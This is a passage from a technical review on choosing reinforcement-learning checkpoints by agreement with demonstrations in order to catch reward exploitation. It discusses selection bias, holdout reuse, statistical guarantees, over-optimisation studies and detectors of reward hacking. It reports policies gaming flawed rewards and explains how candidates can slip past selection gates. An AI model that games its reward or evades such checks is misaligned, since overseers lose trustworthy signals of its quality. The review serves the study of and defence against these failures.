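Developers often use agreement for both training and selection. They clone a policy from most of the demonstrations and hold back the rest. High agreement on the held-back demonstrations is partly a result of training, but it still shows that the policy learned something general about how the demonstrators act. The overlap is a bigger problem when a reinforcement-learning run strongly penalizes moving away from the same reference. Nearly every checkpoint will then pass an agreement check, including any that exploit the reward within the limits of the penalty, so passing is weak evidence. Continued agreement is more informative if only the reward drives the later training, because the policy is then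 not trained to keep agreeing with the demonstrators.

### Checkpoints from one run are not independent

The 50% figure assumes that each new candidate is an independent draw, but checkpoints from one run share a starting policy, a reward and training data, and each is a modified version of the one before. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every checkpoint in the run is acceptable and a 90% chance that none is, while the test still makes independent errors on each checkpoint. If the first checkpoint passes, the chance that it is acceptable is 50%, as before. If the first fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out and the chance returns to 10%. A developer who keeps testing until a checkpoint passes will eventually find one in either kind of run, and it will be acceptable only 10% of the time, the same as if the developer had not tested at all.

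Separate runs can have a milder form of this problem, because one team's training ideas tend to share assumptions. After several failures in a row, the developers should be less confident in the next system that passes.

In most runs, the checkpoints are neither identical nor fully independent. Case A of the invented run contained both good and bad checkpoints, so the gate could separate them. If the policy had begun to exploit its reward before the first save, every checkpoint would have been affected, leaving no good one to select. Developers can get a more varied set of checkpoints by including runs with different rewards or starting policies.

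The argument also assumes that developers accept any candidate that passes. Taking the highest score instead favours whatever produces extreme scores. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 evades the test so well that it always gets the top score. Such candidates make up only about half a percent of those that pass. But if the developers train 1,000 candidates and keep the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that they select an evader. With 20 checkpoints, the chance is only 2%, but that is still enough checkpoints for ordinary sampling error to have a large effect.

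### The best of twenty scores

Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints, each with a true agreement of 0.75, meaning that it would match the reference in 75% of an unlimited supply of decisions. The developers score each checkpoint on 100 independent decisions. The standard error of a score is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 100) = 0.043,

so most scores fall between 0.67 and 0.83. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best checkpoint will therefore score about 0.75 + 1.87 × 0.043 = 0.83. On new decisions it would average 0.75 again, because it was never better than the others.

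This table gives the expected best score for other numbers of checkpoints and decisions, when every checkpoint's true agreement is 0.75.

| Checkpoints | 100 decisions | 400 decisions | 1,600 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of checkpoints and halves when the developers collect four times as many decisions. A gate can also be passed by luck. None of the 20 checkpoints has a true agreement of 0.80, but with 100 decisions and a pass mark of 0.80, each has about a 15% chance of passing. On average about three will pass, and there is a 96% chance that at least one does.

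These figures overstate the problem in one respect, because developers normally score all the checkpoints on the same demonstrations. If the selection set happens to contain many easy decisions, all the scores rise together, which doesn't affect the choice. If ρ is the correlation between the errors in two checkpoints' scores, the expected excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). Suppose that for any two of the 20 checkpoints, one matches the reference and the other doesn't on only 10 decisions in 100. Then ρ is 0.73, and the best score averages 0.79 instead of 0.83.

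Shared demonstrations also make it easier to tell two checkpoints apart. Suppose one has a true agreement of 0.78 and the other 0.75. If the developers score each on its own 100 decisions, the worse checkpoint scores higher about 31% of the time. If they score both on the same 100 decisions, again with 10 where only one checkpoint matches the reference, this falls to about 17%. The reported agreement may still be too high if the shared demonstrations are unusually easy.

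### Counting trajectories instead of time steps

The calculation so far assumed that decisions are independent, but decisions within a recording rarely are. Consecutive video frames from a robot's camera are almost identical, and a demonstrator who grips a cup in an unusual way does so throughout the recording. A selection set of ten recordings with 200 steps each has 2,000 decisions, but it may contain little more information than ten independent decisions would.

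Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this. If each trajectory has m steps, and c is the correlation between the results at two steps of the same trajectory, then n steps are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)c]

independent ones. With 2,000 steps in trajectories of 200 and a correlation of 0.3, the result is 33. The standard error of an agreement of 0.75 is then 0.075, instead of the 0.010 that 2,000 independent decisions would give. If the correlation is 1, the set is worth exactly ten decisions, one per trajectory. Recording more frames per second adds steps but hardly any information, so developers who want a more precise score need more trajectories.

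For choosing between two checkpoints, the correlation that matters is in the difference between their results. If they differ at scattered steps instead of throughout whole trajectories, the set is more useful for ranking them than the formula suggests. Developers can check how much their choice depends on which trajectories they collected by drawing whole trajectories at random, with replacement, to build many selection sets of the original size. If the same checkpoint wins in most of these sets, the choice does not depend much on the trajectories collected, but if the winner keeps changing, developers have little reason to prefer the original winner to the runners-up.

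### Noise and bias

More demonstrations reduce sampling error, but a selection score can also be wrong in a way that no amount of data corrects. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, separate the two problems. Let G be a model's true performance and g an estimate of it from a finite sample. Averaged over possible samples,

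E[(g − G)²] = (E[g] − G)² + E[(g − E[g])²].

The first term on the right is the squared bias, where the bias is the difference between the average estimate and the truth. The second is the variance, or noise, which comes from the sample the developers happened to draw.

Cawley and Talbot argue that low variance matters at least as much as low bias when choosing a model. An estimate that is 0.1 too high for every checkpoint is badly biased but still leads to the right choice. Bias does harm when it differs between checkpoints. Agreement has this kind of bias in Case B of the invented run, where it penalizes the better checkpoints. Even imitators can outperform their demonstrators: Hussenot and colleagues found that some of their clones outscored the expert they had copied. Even if the developers had unlimited demonstrations and knew each checkpoint's agreement exactly, they might still choose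 the wrong checkpoint.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give some idea of the size of both problems. They studied which checkpoint a developer should keep when a language model learns to solve mathematics problems from worked answers. Their main analysis covers 60 completed runs with Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. The runs involve no reward, so they can't show whether selection protects against exploitation, but they show how well a limited selection set identifies a good checkpoint.

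Chang and colleagues compared three selection rules. The first picks the checkpoint that generates the most correct answers to the held-out questions. The second picks the checkpoint with the lowest negative log-likelihood on the held-out worked answers, which is the log-likelihood form of agreement with demonstrations. The third finds the most common answer to each question among the run's checkpoints, then picks the checkpoint that gives these answers most often. They call the third rule "checkpoint agreement", but it compares checkpoints with each other, not with a trusted reference.

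They applied each rule with 32 examples and with the full selection set of 305 to 313, then measured the chosen checkpoint's accuracy on separate test questions. The figures below are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Selection rule | Gain from using the full set instead of 32 examples | Full set, compared with keeping the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Most correct answers | +0.32 [+0.10, +0.56] | +0.01 [−0.33, +0.35] |
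| Most common answers | +0.29 [+0.11, +0.50] | +0.15 [−0.08, +0.37] |
| Lowest demonstration loss | +0.05 [−0.05, +0.14] | −0.70 [−1.37, −0.09] |

Noise seems to be the main problem for the rule that counts correct answers. With 32 examples, its choices were 0.31 points less accurate than the last checkpoint, although the interval included zero, and the deficit disappeared with the full set. Demonstration loss behaved like a biased measure. Its choices were almost as good with 32 examples as with 300, but they remained worse than the last checkpoint. Researchers working with robomimic, a set of robot manipulation tasks, also found that more validation data did not help.

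Chang and colleagues then fixed their procedure and trained 12 new runs on commonsense questions. Selecting by demonstration loss with 1,024 questions again gave worse checkpoints than the last one, by 0.96 points. In another 12 mathematics runs with a larger selection set, the deficit was only 0.10 points, with an interval from −0.97 to +1.36. The bias is therefore clearer in some experiments than in others, and the study does not establish its cause.

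In another of their experiments, almost all of the apparent gain from selecting a checkpoint came from choosing and measuring on the same questions. For each of 75 runs, they split the test questions into halves in 200 different ways, took the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. The selected checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used for selection, but only 0.05 points better on the other half, with an interval from −0.22 to +0.34.

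In the study's typical run, the best checkpoint scored 3.5 points higher than the worst, so the choice could matter a good deal. But keeping the last checkpoint avoided most of the loss and required no selection data. That default is less safe when a run can exploit its reward, because the exploitation has had the most time to develop by the last checkpoint.

### Repeated use of one selection set

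Scoring 20 checkpoints once is a limited form of search, but developers usually go further. For example, they might lower a gate from 0.70 to 0.65 because it rejects a checkpoint they like, switch from match rate to log-likelihood because the ranking looks odd, or change the learning rate and train again because the whole run scores poorly. Each decision uses information about the same selection set, so the final system is partly fitted to that set's peculiarities.

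Cawley and Talbot demonstrated this overfitting on a problem where they knew the true answer. They generated 1,000 data sets of 64 points each and trained a classifier on each one. They then adjusted the classifier's settings step by step to lower its cross-validation error, which is estimated by training on three quarters of the points, testing on the remaining quarter, and repeating this for each quarter. On average, this estimate fell throughout, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the later adjustments fitted chance features of the sample. The curves resemble those of over-optimisation, with the selection score in place of the training reward. In their experiments on standard data sets, this overfitting often affected performance as much as the choice of learning algorithm did.

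Selection becomes more like training when the selection score guides new training. A developer who retrains until agreement is high is optimising for agreement, although much less efficiently than gradient descent would. The selection set then influences the model through the developer's decisions, even if it never enters the training program.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why this is harder to correct than the best-of-twenty problem. If developers fix the list of candidates before they look at the held-out data, they can correct for the number of candidates. If each new candidate depends on earlier results, they must correct for every sequence of candidates they might have tried.

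The more each check reveals, the more of these paths there are and the weaker the guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of n independent results exceeds its true value by t or more to exp(−2nt²). For one candidate fixed in advance, 500 decisions and an overestimate of 0.10, the limit is 0.000045. If the developers have already checked ten earlier candidates and learned only whether each passed or failed, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences of answers, each of which could have led to a different final candidate. Multiplying the limit by 1,024 gives 0.046, which is still a useful guarantee. If they had instead seen each score to two decimal places, there would be about 10²⁰ possible sequences, and the same calculation would guarantee nothing.

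This argument suggests that developers can use a gate that reports only "pass" or "fail" more often than a ranked list of scores before they overfit the selection set, because the gate reveals less about the set. They lose this advantage if they also look at the scores.

Dwork and colleagues built a more efficient method, Thresholdout, in which the analyst can use the held-out data only through an algorithm. The analyst proposes a quantity to measure, and the algorithm compares its average on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two averages are close, the algorithm confirms only that they are close. If they differ, it returns an estimate with added noise, so that the analyst learns little about any particular example. The number of quantities it can check grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the analyst's results do not overfit too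 often. The guarantee requires independent samples, so a robotics team would have to treat each trajectory as one example, and the few dozen trajectories in a typical robot data set would be too few for the guarantee to help much.

### Keeping the choice separate from the test

Most teams can avoid the worst of these problems with a few rules that they set before training:

1. Split the demonstrations by whole trajectory into a training part, a selection set and a test set. Keep closely related items together, such as several versions of one question. In the main analysis by Chang and colleagues, the 305 examples in one selection set came from only 244 source questions.
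2. Use only the training part to calculate anything that the policy depends on, including the averages and ranges that rescale its inputs.
3. Write down the measure of agreement, the pass mark, the rule for ties and what to do if no checkpoint passes. An earlier run can help to set the pass mark, but it needs its own selection demonstrations.
4. Score the checkpoints on the selection set, apply the rule and record the choice.
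5. Evaluate the chosen checkpoint on the test set once. Evaluate the last checkpoint as well, to see whether selection gained anything, and calculate the margin of error by resampling trajectories.

If the team changes the policy because of a poor test result, the test set has become a selection set. The next version needs new test data.

Tian, Tang and Wu (2026) used a similar procedure in *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, but they selected by results rather than agreement. They trained a language model to write drawing code that reproduces a given picture. They used 150 of 1,095 held-out examples to choose among six checkpoints and reserved the other 945. They chose the checkpoint at step 100 because it scored best on every measure they compared. They fixed this choice, and the rule for picking between the model's first and corrected drafts, before using the reserved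 set.

The chosen checkpoint produced a valid picture for 97.33% of the 150 selection examples, but for only 94.18% of the reserved ones. Some of the drop may be due to luck in the selection, since the runner-up, at step 125, produced only three fewer valid pictures. The two sets also contain somewhat different proportions of material from research papers, code repositories and a question-and-answer site, which could explain part of the drop. Reporting only the first figure would have overstated the result by about three points. Comparisons between versions of the method also used the 150 examples, so they carry more risk of overfitting than the final result.

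*WireCraft* (Zhu, ElMallah and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated and physical tasks in which robots handle wires, uses a weaker procedure. The researchers trained several policies to plug in a connector. They ranked each policy's checkpoints by how often the robot brought the connector near the socket, kept the best three, and reported the best of those. They used the evaluation trials themselves for the ranking, which they acknowledge makes the figures optimistic. They avoided going further and choosing by the stricter measure, successful insertion.

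If 20 checkpoints each had a 50% chance of succeeding on any attempt, and each made 64 attempts, the best would appear to succeed about 62% of the time. Two of the policies in this comparison had 20 saved checkpoints, and the researchers report 64 trials for each checkpoint they kept. This bias also depends on the number of checkpoints, and one policy had only five, so it doesn't affect all the policies equally.

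For the physical robot, Zhu and colleagues chose checkpoints by agreement. They saved a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, picked the one with the lowest action error on held-out human demonstrations, and then ran 20 separate trials on the robot. Because the trials played no part in the choice, the success rates do not have the same optimistic bias. But each task had only five held-out demonstrations, which is very little information for choosing among 16 checkpoints. For the policies that learned only from real demonstrations, the researchers also included the held-out ones when they calculated the averages and ranges used to rescale the data. This small leak means the selection demonstrations were not entirely separate from training.

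### Guarantees over many candidates

Careful splitting gives an honest estimate for the chosen checkpoint, but it doesn't guarantee that the checkpoint meets a standard. *Learn then Test* (2021) shows how to get this guarantee when there are many candidates. The developers first set a limit α on the risk they will accept. For each candidate, they test the hypothesis that its true risk exceeds α by calculating a p-value, which measures how surprising the observed result would be if the hypothesis were true. They then correct for the number of hypotheses and keep the candidates for which they can reject the hypothesis. With high probability, every candidate they keep has a risk within the limit.

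*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives a simple formula for the p-value, based on Hoeffding's inequality. If Q̂ is the average risk on m independent examples, then

p = exp(−2m(α − Q̂)²)

when Q̂ is below α, and p is 1 otherwise.

For an agreement gate, the risk can be the rate of mismatches with the reference. To require a true agreement of at least 0.70, the developers set α to 0.30. The invented run has six checkpoints, so the simplest correction keeps the overall chance of a false pass below 5% by requiring each p-value to be at most 0.05/6, or 0.0083. With 100 decisions, a checkpoint must then score at least 0.86 under Hoeffding's inequality. None of the six does, including the clone at step 0, which scored 0.82. An exact binomial calculation is less cautious, but it would still pass only the clone.

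Suppose instead that the developers had 1,000 independent decisions and found the same agreement rates. The required score falls to 0.75, so the checkpoints from step 0 to step 600 pass and those at steps 800 and 1,000 fail. Because the 5% limit covers the whole list of passing checkpoints, the developers can choose among them however they like, including by highest reward, without weakening the guarantee. They would take step 600, as the simple gate did, but with a stated limit on the chance that its true agreement is below 0.70.

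Small robot data sets can't support a guarantee of this kind. If the developers treat trajectories as the independent examples and have only five, even perfect agreement gives a p-value of 0.41. Adding checkpoints matters much less than having too few trajectories. With 1,000 decisions, going from six checkpoints to 20 raises the required score by less than 0.01.

The guarantee also covers only the risk that the developers measured. In Case B of the invented run, steps 800 and 1,000 are the best policies, and the procedure rejects both with more confidence than before. A developer with enough reliable judgements of quality could instead use the rate of bad outcomes as the risk, which would remove this bias.

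Seldonian algorithms, a family of learning methods with a built-in safety test, handle the many-candidates problem by splitting the data in two. The algorithm uses the first part to train and to choose a single candidate, after searching through any number of them. It uses the second part to calculate an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the candidate's rate of undesirable behaviour. If the limit is acceptable, it returns the candidate; otherwise it reports that it found no solution. Because only one candidate reaches the safety test, the test needs no correction for the number searched. With 1,000 decisions in the safety set, the candidate in the example above would need a score of 0.74.

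The disadvantage is that the algorithm can't fall back on the second-best candidate if the first one fails. Developers will be tempted to adjust the training and rerun the safety test on the same data, but each attempt gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass by luck. For each attempt, they need either new safety data or a stricter level based on how many attempts they plan to make.

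## Experiments on reward-trained policies with a known true objective

It is hard to check in ordinary training whether harmful policies lie further from a trusted reference than useful ones, so researchers build artificial cases with a computable true objective. They write the objective down, or use a large model in its place, and derive a flawed training reward from it. They then train policies on the flawed reward, score them on the true objective, and measure how far each policy has moved from a reference. A gate based on this distance could work if quality falls at a predictable distance, or if bad policies are usually further away than good ones.

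Karwowski and colleagues tested their stopping rule this way, and Laidlaw and colleagues did the same with their penalties. The design avoids the cost of human judges, but the researchers choose the flaw in the reward, so the results can't show how often ordinary rewards fail.

### Quality and distance in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality rises and then falls as a language model trains on an imperfect reward. Their true objective was the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained each policy on the score from one of these smaller models. The reference was the policy before reinforcement learning, a GPT-3 model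 that had learned to imitate human demonstrations.

Let d be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from this reference. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score closely followed the formula

R(d) = d (α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the results. Quality peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.4, for example, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 20 nats.

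The formula implies a fairly flat peak, whatever the constants. A policy at half the best KL has 95% of the maximum gain, and one at twice the best KL has 92%. For larger errors, overshooting loses much more of the gain than undershooting. A policy at a quarter of the best KL still has 85% of the maximum gain, but one at four times the best KL has only 61%, and one at about 7.4 times is no better than the reference. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies is therefore safer setting the KL limit too low than too high.

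Finding the peak is difficult because its position depends heavily on β. If β is 0.5 instead of 0.4, the best KL drops from 20 nats to 7.4, and a developer who kept the old limit would get 82% of the possible gain. Gao and colleagues found that β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while α hardly changed, so policies trained with a larger reward model could reach a higher KL before their gold scores started to fall. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, which suggests that developers could find the limit on a small policy and apply it to a larger one. But this compares only two sizes, and fitting the constants requires gold scores, which developers don't normally have.

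Most of the runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the score settle earlier, which they compare to early stopping. This favours checkpoint selection, because a developer who trains without a penalty and picks a checkpoint at the right distance should get as good a policy as one who trains with the penalty. They warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings.

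The experiment gives less support for using KL to detect over-optimisation. In these runs KL rose steadily throughout training, both while quality was improving and while it was declining, so it ranked the checkpoints in the same order as step count. Choosing the checkpoint closest to the reference would always have returned the starting policy, and a KL gate would have worked as a limit on training time.

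A KL limit also doesn't carry over from one kind of optimisation to another. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers gives a KL divergence of only about 10 nats from the reference. Reinforcement learning reached the same quality at a much higher KL. They point out that some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting either the training reward or the true reward.

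The gold model is a weaker test than human judgement would be. The smaller reward models learned from its labels and shared its architecture, so they may have resembled it more closely than a reward model resembles people. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what human labellers choose and what they want.

### What later work has confirmed and changed

Later experiments with this design have reproduced the rise and fall. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) trained a gold model on 57,000 preference pairs and compared several training methods starting from the same 7-billion-parameter policy. Most of the methods over-optimised. The paper's own method, which discourages answers unlike those the reward model learned from, avoided the decline at larger KL distances. A KL gate fitted to an ordinary run could therefore reject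 good checkpoints from a run that used this method.

Whether and when quality declines also depends on the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical questions, with another language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. The weaker of two checkers agreed with a panel of reference models on 76–82% of judgements, and the stronger on 92%. Under the weaker checker, scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark not used in training, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. Under the stronger one, scores were still improving at the last checkpoint, although the panel still rejected some of the criteria that the checker newly marked as met. Stopping at step 200 would have helped the first run but ended the second too early, much as in Cases A and B of the invented run.

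Other results cast doubt on whether distance from the starting policy alone determines quality. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) tested reference resets, which periodically replace the KL penalty's reference with a more recent copy of the policy. In theory, training with k such stages should end at the same policy as a single stage with a penalty k times weaker. The training rewards were similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The researchers attribute the difference to the path of training, which a calculation of the final optimum ignores. If the two policies also end up about equally far from the starting policy, as the theory implies, neither training reward nor distance would identify the better one.

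Gao and colleagues had also predicted that, if α and β stayed constant, the benefit of collecting new judgements and retraining the reward model between rounds would grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining with a gold model and found that over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared. Improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust option, though it left less room for optimisation.

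*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) refines the theory by treating the distance a policy may move and the amount of preference data as separate budgets. The original formula included the effect of the data in its constants. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reviews several remedies that reduce over-optimisation, including using ensembles of reward models and averaging their weights. It also cites a proof that a chi-squared penalty gives guarantees that a KL penalty cannot, which agrees with Laidlaw and colleagues' preference for chi-squared.

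### Comparing unknown policies with a trusted one

The closest test of screening by agreement is in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), who trained policies on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment, and in the video game Riverraid. In five of the nine cases, greater capability, usually from a larger network, led to a lower true reward, and in four of those the drop was abrupt. For example, small policies rewarded for average traffic speed let their cars merge onto a motorway, but larger ones learned to block the ramp, as happened in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation.

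The researchers also varied training time in Riverraid, where the true objective was to survive while flying smoothly and the training reward gave smoothness too little weight. The training reward and the true reward rose together at first, but the true reward fell as training continued.

Another experiment compared the training reward with the true reward over 30 trials for each of two checkpoints, one from the first 1% of training and the other with the highest training reward. The two rewards usually remained positively correlated even when the policy exploited the difference between them. Finding a positive correlation in a few trials therefore does not rule out exploitation.

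Pan and colleagues then asked whether a detector could find the bad policies without seeing the true reward. They gave the detector a trusted policy that people had verified as acceptable. In practice this was a small or medium-sized network, because the smaller networks had performed reasonably without exploiting the reward. One of the researchers used the true rewards to label the other policies acceptable or problematic, leaving out the ambiguous ones. This gave five tasks with 10 to 23 policies each.

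The detector works in four steps:

1. Run the unknown policy several times, 5 times in traffic and 32 in the pandemic.
2. At regular intervals, record the probabilities it gives to its possible actions.
3. Ask the trusted policy for its own probabilities in the same situation, and calculate the distance between the two distributions.
4. Combine the distances into one score for the policy, either their mean or their range, which is the largest distance minus the smallest.

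The distance is either the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, a similar measure based on the square roots of the probabilities. The method measures agreement in situations the unknown policy encounters, not those the reference encounters.

The results are areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). An AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher distance score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%. The pandemic task had six problematic policies and seven acceptable ones, or 42 pairs. The problematic policy had the higher mean Jensen-Shannon score in 19 of them, an AUROC of 45%.

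| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Motorway merge, speed measured only near the ramp | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Motorway merge, speed instead of commuting time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Motorway bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
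| Pandemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Mean Jensen-Shannon divergence scored between 45% and 89%, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The distances clearly carried some information, but no single way of combining them worked on every task. In the pandemic task, the range did much better than either mean. The larger policy tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one, so the two may have differed sharply on a few days and agreed on most others. A mean hides this kind of difference, as in the fork-in-the-road example. But the range did worse than the mean in three of the four traffic tasks, and a developer without labels wouldn't know which to use.

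The poor result for mean distance in the third task may be partly due to the trusted reference policy, a tiny network with one hidden layer of four units. Larger policies that behaved acceptably may also have differed from it a good deal, which would make distance a poor guide to harm.

These percentages are also imprecise. Two of the tasks had only three acceptable policies, so a different score for one of those policies could have changed the task's AUROC by up to 33 percentage points.

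AUROC measures how well a detector ranks policies, but a gate also needs a pass mark. Pan and colleagues report the best F-1 score that any pass mark could achieve. F-1 combines the share of rejected policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that the detector rejects. In the first task, the best F-1 was 0.824 for all three detectors. Rejecting all ten policies would have given the same score, because seven of them were problematic. A detector with an AUROC of 81% can therefore be no better by this measure than rejecting every policy, even when the pass mark is set by someone who knows which policies are problematic.

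These results may not fully apply to checkpoint selection, because the policies differed in model size and were not checkpoints of one run. Checkpoints share a network and a starting point, so harmless differences between them may be smaller, which would make exploitation easier to detect. But neighbouring checkpoints may be so similar that a gate misses the start of exploitation. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

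The reference also differed in that it was another policy trained on the flawed reward, and the detector could query it in any situation. Measuring agreement on recorded demonstrations might not reveal a car that never leaves the ramp, because a demonstrator who always merges would never be recorded in that situation.

A usable reference may not exist. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers tasks that lack a reasonably good reference policy. A strong penalty for departing from the reference makes the trained policy perform poorly too, while a weak penalty lets it exploit the reward. The same tradeoff applies when setting how closely a checkpoint must agree with the reference to pass.

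### Distance inside a reward model

For language models, a distance between action probabilities also counts harmless differences in wording. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure distance in a reward model's internal representation instead. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each prompt and answer into 128 or 256 numbers before predicting a score. It is trained to keep information that helps predict human preferences in these numbers, and is penalised for keeping any other information about the text.

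The reference is a set of answers from the supervised model, the policy before reinforcement learning. If μ is the average of their representations and Σ their covariance matrix, the distance of a new answer with representation s is

D(s) = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)].

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each departure relative to how much the reference answers vary in that direction. If the reference answers have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 along two uncorrelated axes, moving one unit along the first axis gives a distance of 1, and moving one unit along the second gives a distance of 10.

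Miao and colleagues calculate how unusual each answer's distance would be if the reference representations followed a normal distribution. For representations of 128 numbers, the squared distance of a reference answer would then average 128, and only 1% of reference answers would exceed about 168. A checkpoint's outlier score is the share of its answers beyond such a threshold. The researchers first remove extreme reference answers to improve the normal approximation, but the true rate of false alarms still may not be 1%.

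They tested the measure on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on 15 sets of prompts. GPT-4 labelled an answer as exploiting the reward if it was badly repetitive, needlessly cautious or largely off topic. In plots of the distances, these answers cluster well apart from both the reference answers and the trained policy's normal answers. The outlier score stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. This sharp rise is more useful for choosing a checkpoint than the steady rise of KL in Gao and colleagues' runs, because it gives the developer a natural place to stop.

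The separation depended on both the representation and the distance measure. In an ordinary reward model's representation, outliers did not reliably coincide with exploitation. In InfoRM's representation, the groups overlapped heavily when measured by straight-line distance, and cosine distance did not separate them either. Miao and colleagues present these comparisons as plots, without detection or false-alarm rates, so the method can't be ranked against Pan and colleagues' detectors.

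The researchers also used the outlier score to decide when to stop training, which is close to using it to accept or reject checkpoints. The policy was a Llama2-7B model trained on an ordinary reward model, so it was not optimising against InfoRM. On two sets of prompts, stopping this way gave substantially better answers than training to the end. It also beat a KL penalty with a hand-tuned strength.

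This result is encouraging, but unlike the other experiments, this one had no known true objective. GPT-4 both judged the quality of the answers and labelled the exploitation, so anything it overlooks affects both. The labels cover conspicuous faults such as repetition, and GPT-4 would probably not label an answer as exploitation if it was fluent and relevant but wrong. The reference was also the supervised model's own output. A developer could run held-out human answers through InfoRM instead, but the experiments did not test that.

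### When exploitation begins

How often developers need to save checkpoints depends on how soon exploitation begins. In an openly released coding benchmark, Qwen3-4B learned to exploit its reward within about 80 to 100 steps in every observed 200-step run. Before training, it did so or tried to in only 0.09% of its answers, so early checkpoints in these runs were largely free of the behaviour. Saving every 20 steps would have captured several of these checkpoints, but saving every 200 would have kept only the starting and final models.

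The figure of 80 to 100 steps does not apply to training in general. *SimHack* (2026) collected 325 reinforcement-learning runs on coding problems under 33 training recipes. When exploitation took hold depended on the recipe and chance, as well as on how readily the model exploited the reward at the start. Sampling more answers per problem brought exploitation on sooner, and ordering the problems from easy to hard made it worse. The paper's simulator predicted onset with a median error of 11.3%. For a run where exploitation takes hold at step 90, that is about 10 steps, which would be accurate enough to decide when to start saving checkpoints more often.

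### The missing experiment

The main gap in the evidence is that no published study appears to have chosen checkpoints from a single reward-trained run by their agreement with held-out demonstrations and compared this with choosing by reward. The nearest studies of checkpoint selection use other signals. Nguyen and colleagues combine the training reward with the model's uncertainty, both taken from the training log, so that they don't need held-out data. Tian and colleagues use held-out examples but select by results rather than agreement.

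A few additions to Gao and colleagues' set-up would fill the gap. Researchers would hold back some human demonstrations from the starting policy's training, save checkpoints throughout the run, and measure the log-likelihood each checkpoint assigns to those demonstrations. They could then apply the three selection rules and compare the gold scores of the chosen checkpoints over several runs. Some runs should use a reward model good enough that quality keeps rising, because they could measure how much real improvement the gate discards only in those runs.

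## Imitation-learning experiments in simulation and on robots

Imitation-learning experiments come close to the missing experiment. The policy learns by copying demonstrations, usually without a reward to exploit, and researchers can then run the saved policies and count how often each one completes the task. The results show whether agreement identifies policies that work, but not whether it exposes policies that exploit a reward. They may make agreement look weaker than it would be after reinforcement learning, because policies cloned from the same demonstrator often differ only slightly, whereas a policy that exploits its reward may do things no demonstrator would.

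### Choosing among thousands of simulated agents

Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, studied how to choose training settings when the task's true reward can't be observed. They trained more than 10,000 agents in nine simulated environments where they knew the reward, and used it to judge the choices. In five environments, a simulated body learned to walk, run or hop. In the other four, a robot hand opened a door, hammered a nail, turned a pen or moved an object.

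The researchers used three learning algorithms. Behavioural cloning fits the demonstrated actions directly. Adversarial imitation learning trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and rewards the agent for fooling it. PWIL rewards the agent for keeping its situations and actions close to the demonstrator's. For each algorithm and environment, they trained agents with 100 combinations of settings and five random seeds.

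They then simulated a developer who received 25 of the 100 combinations at random and chose the final policy that scored best on a given measure of imitation. They looked up that policy's true reward and repeated the process 100 times for each measure. In a second version, which was a form of checkpoint selection, the developer could choose any of the 20 checkpoints evaluated during each run, for a total of 500 candidates.

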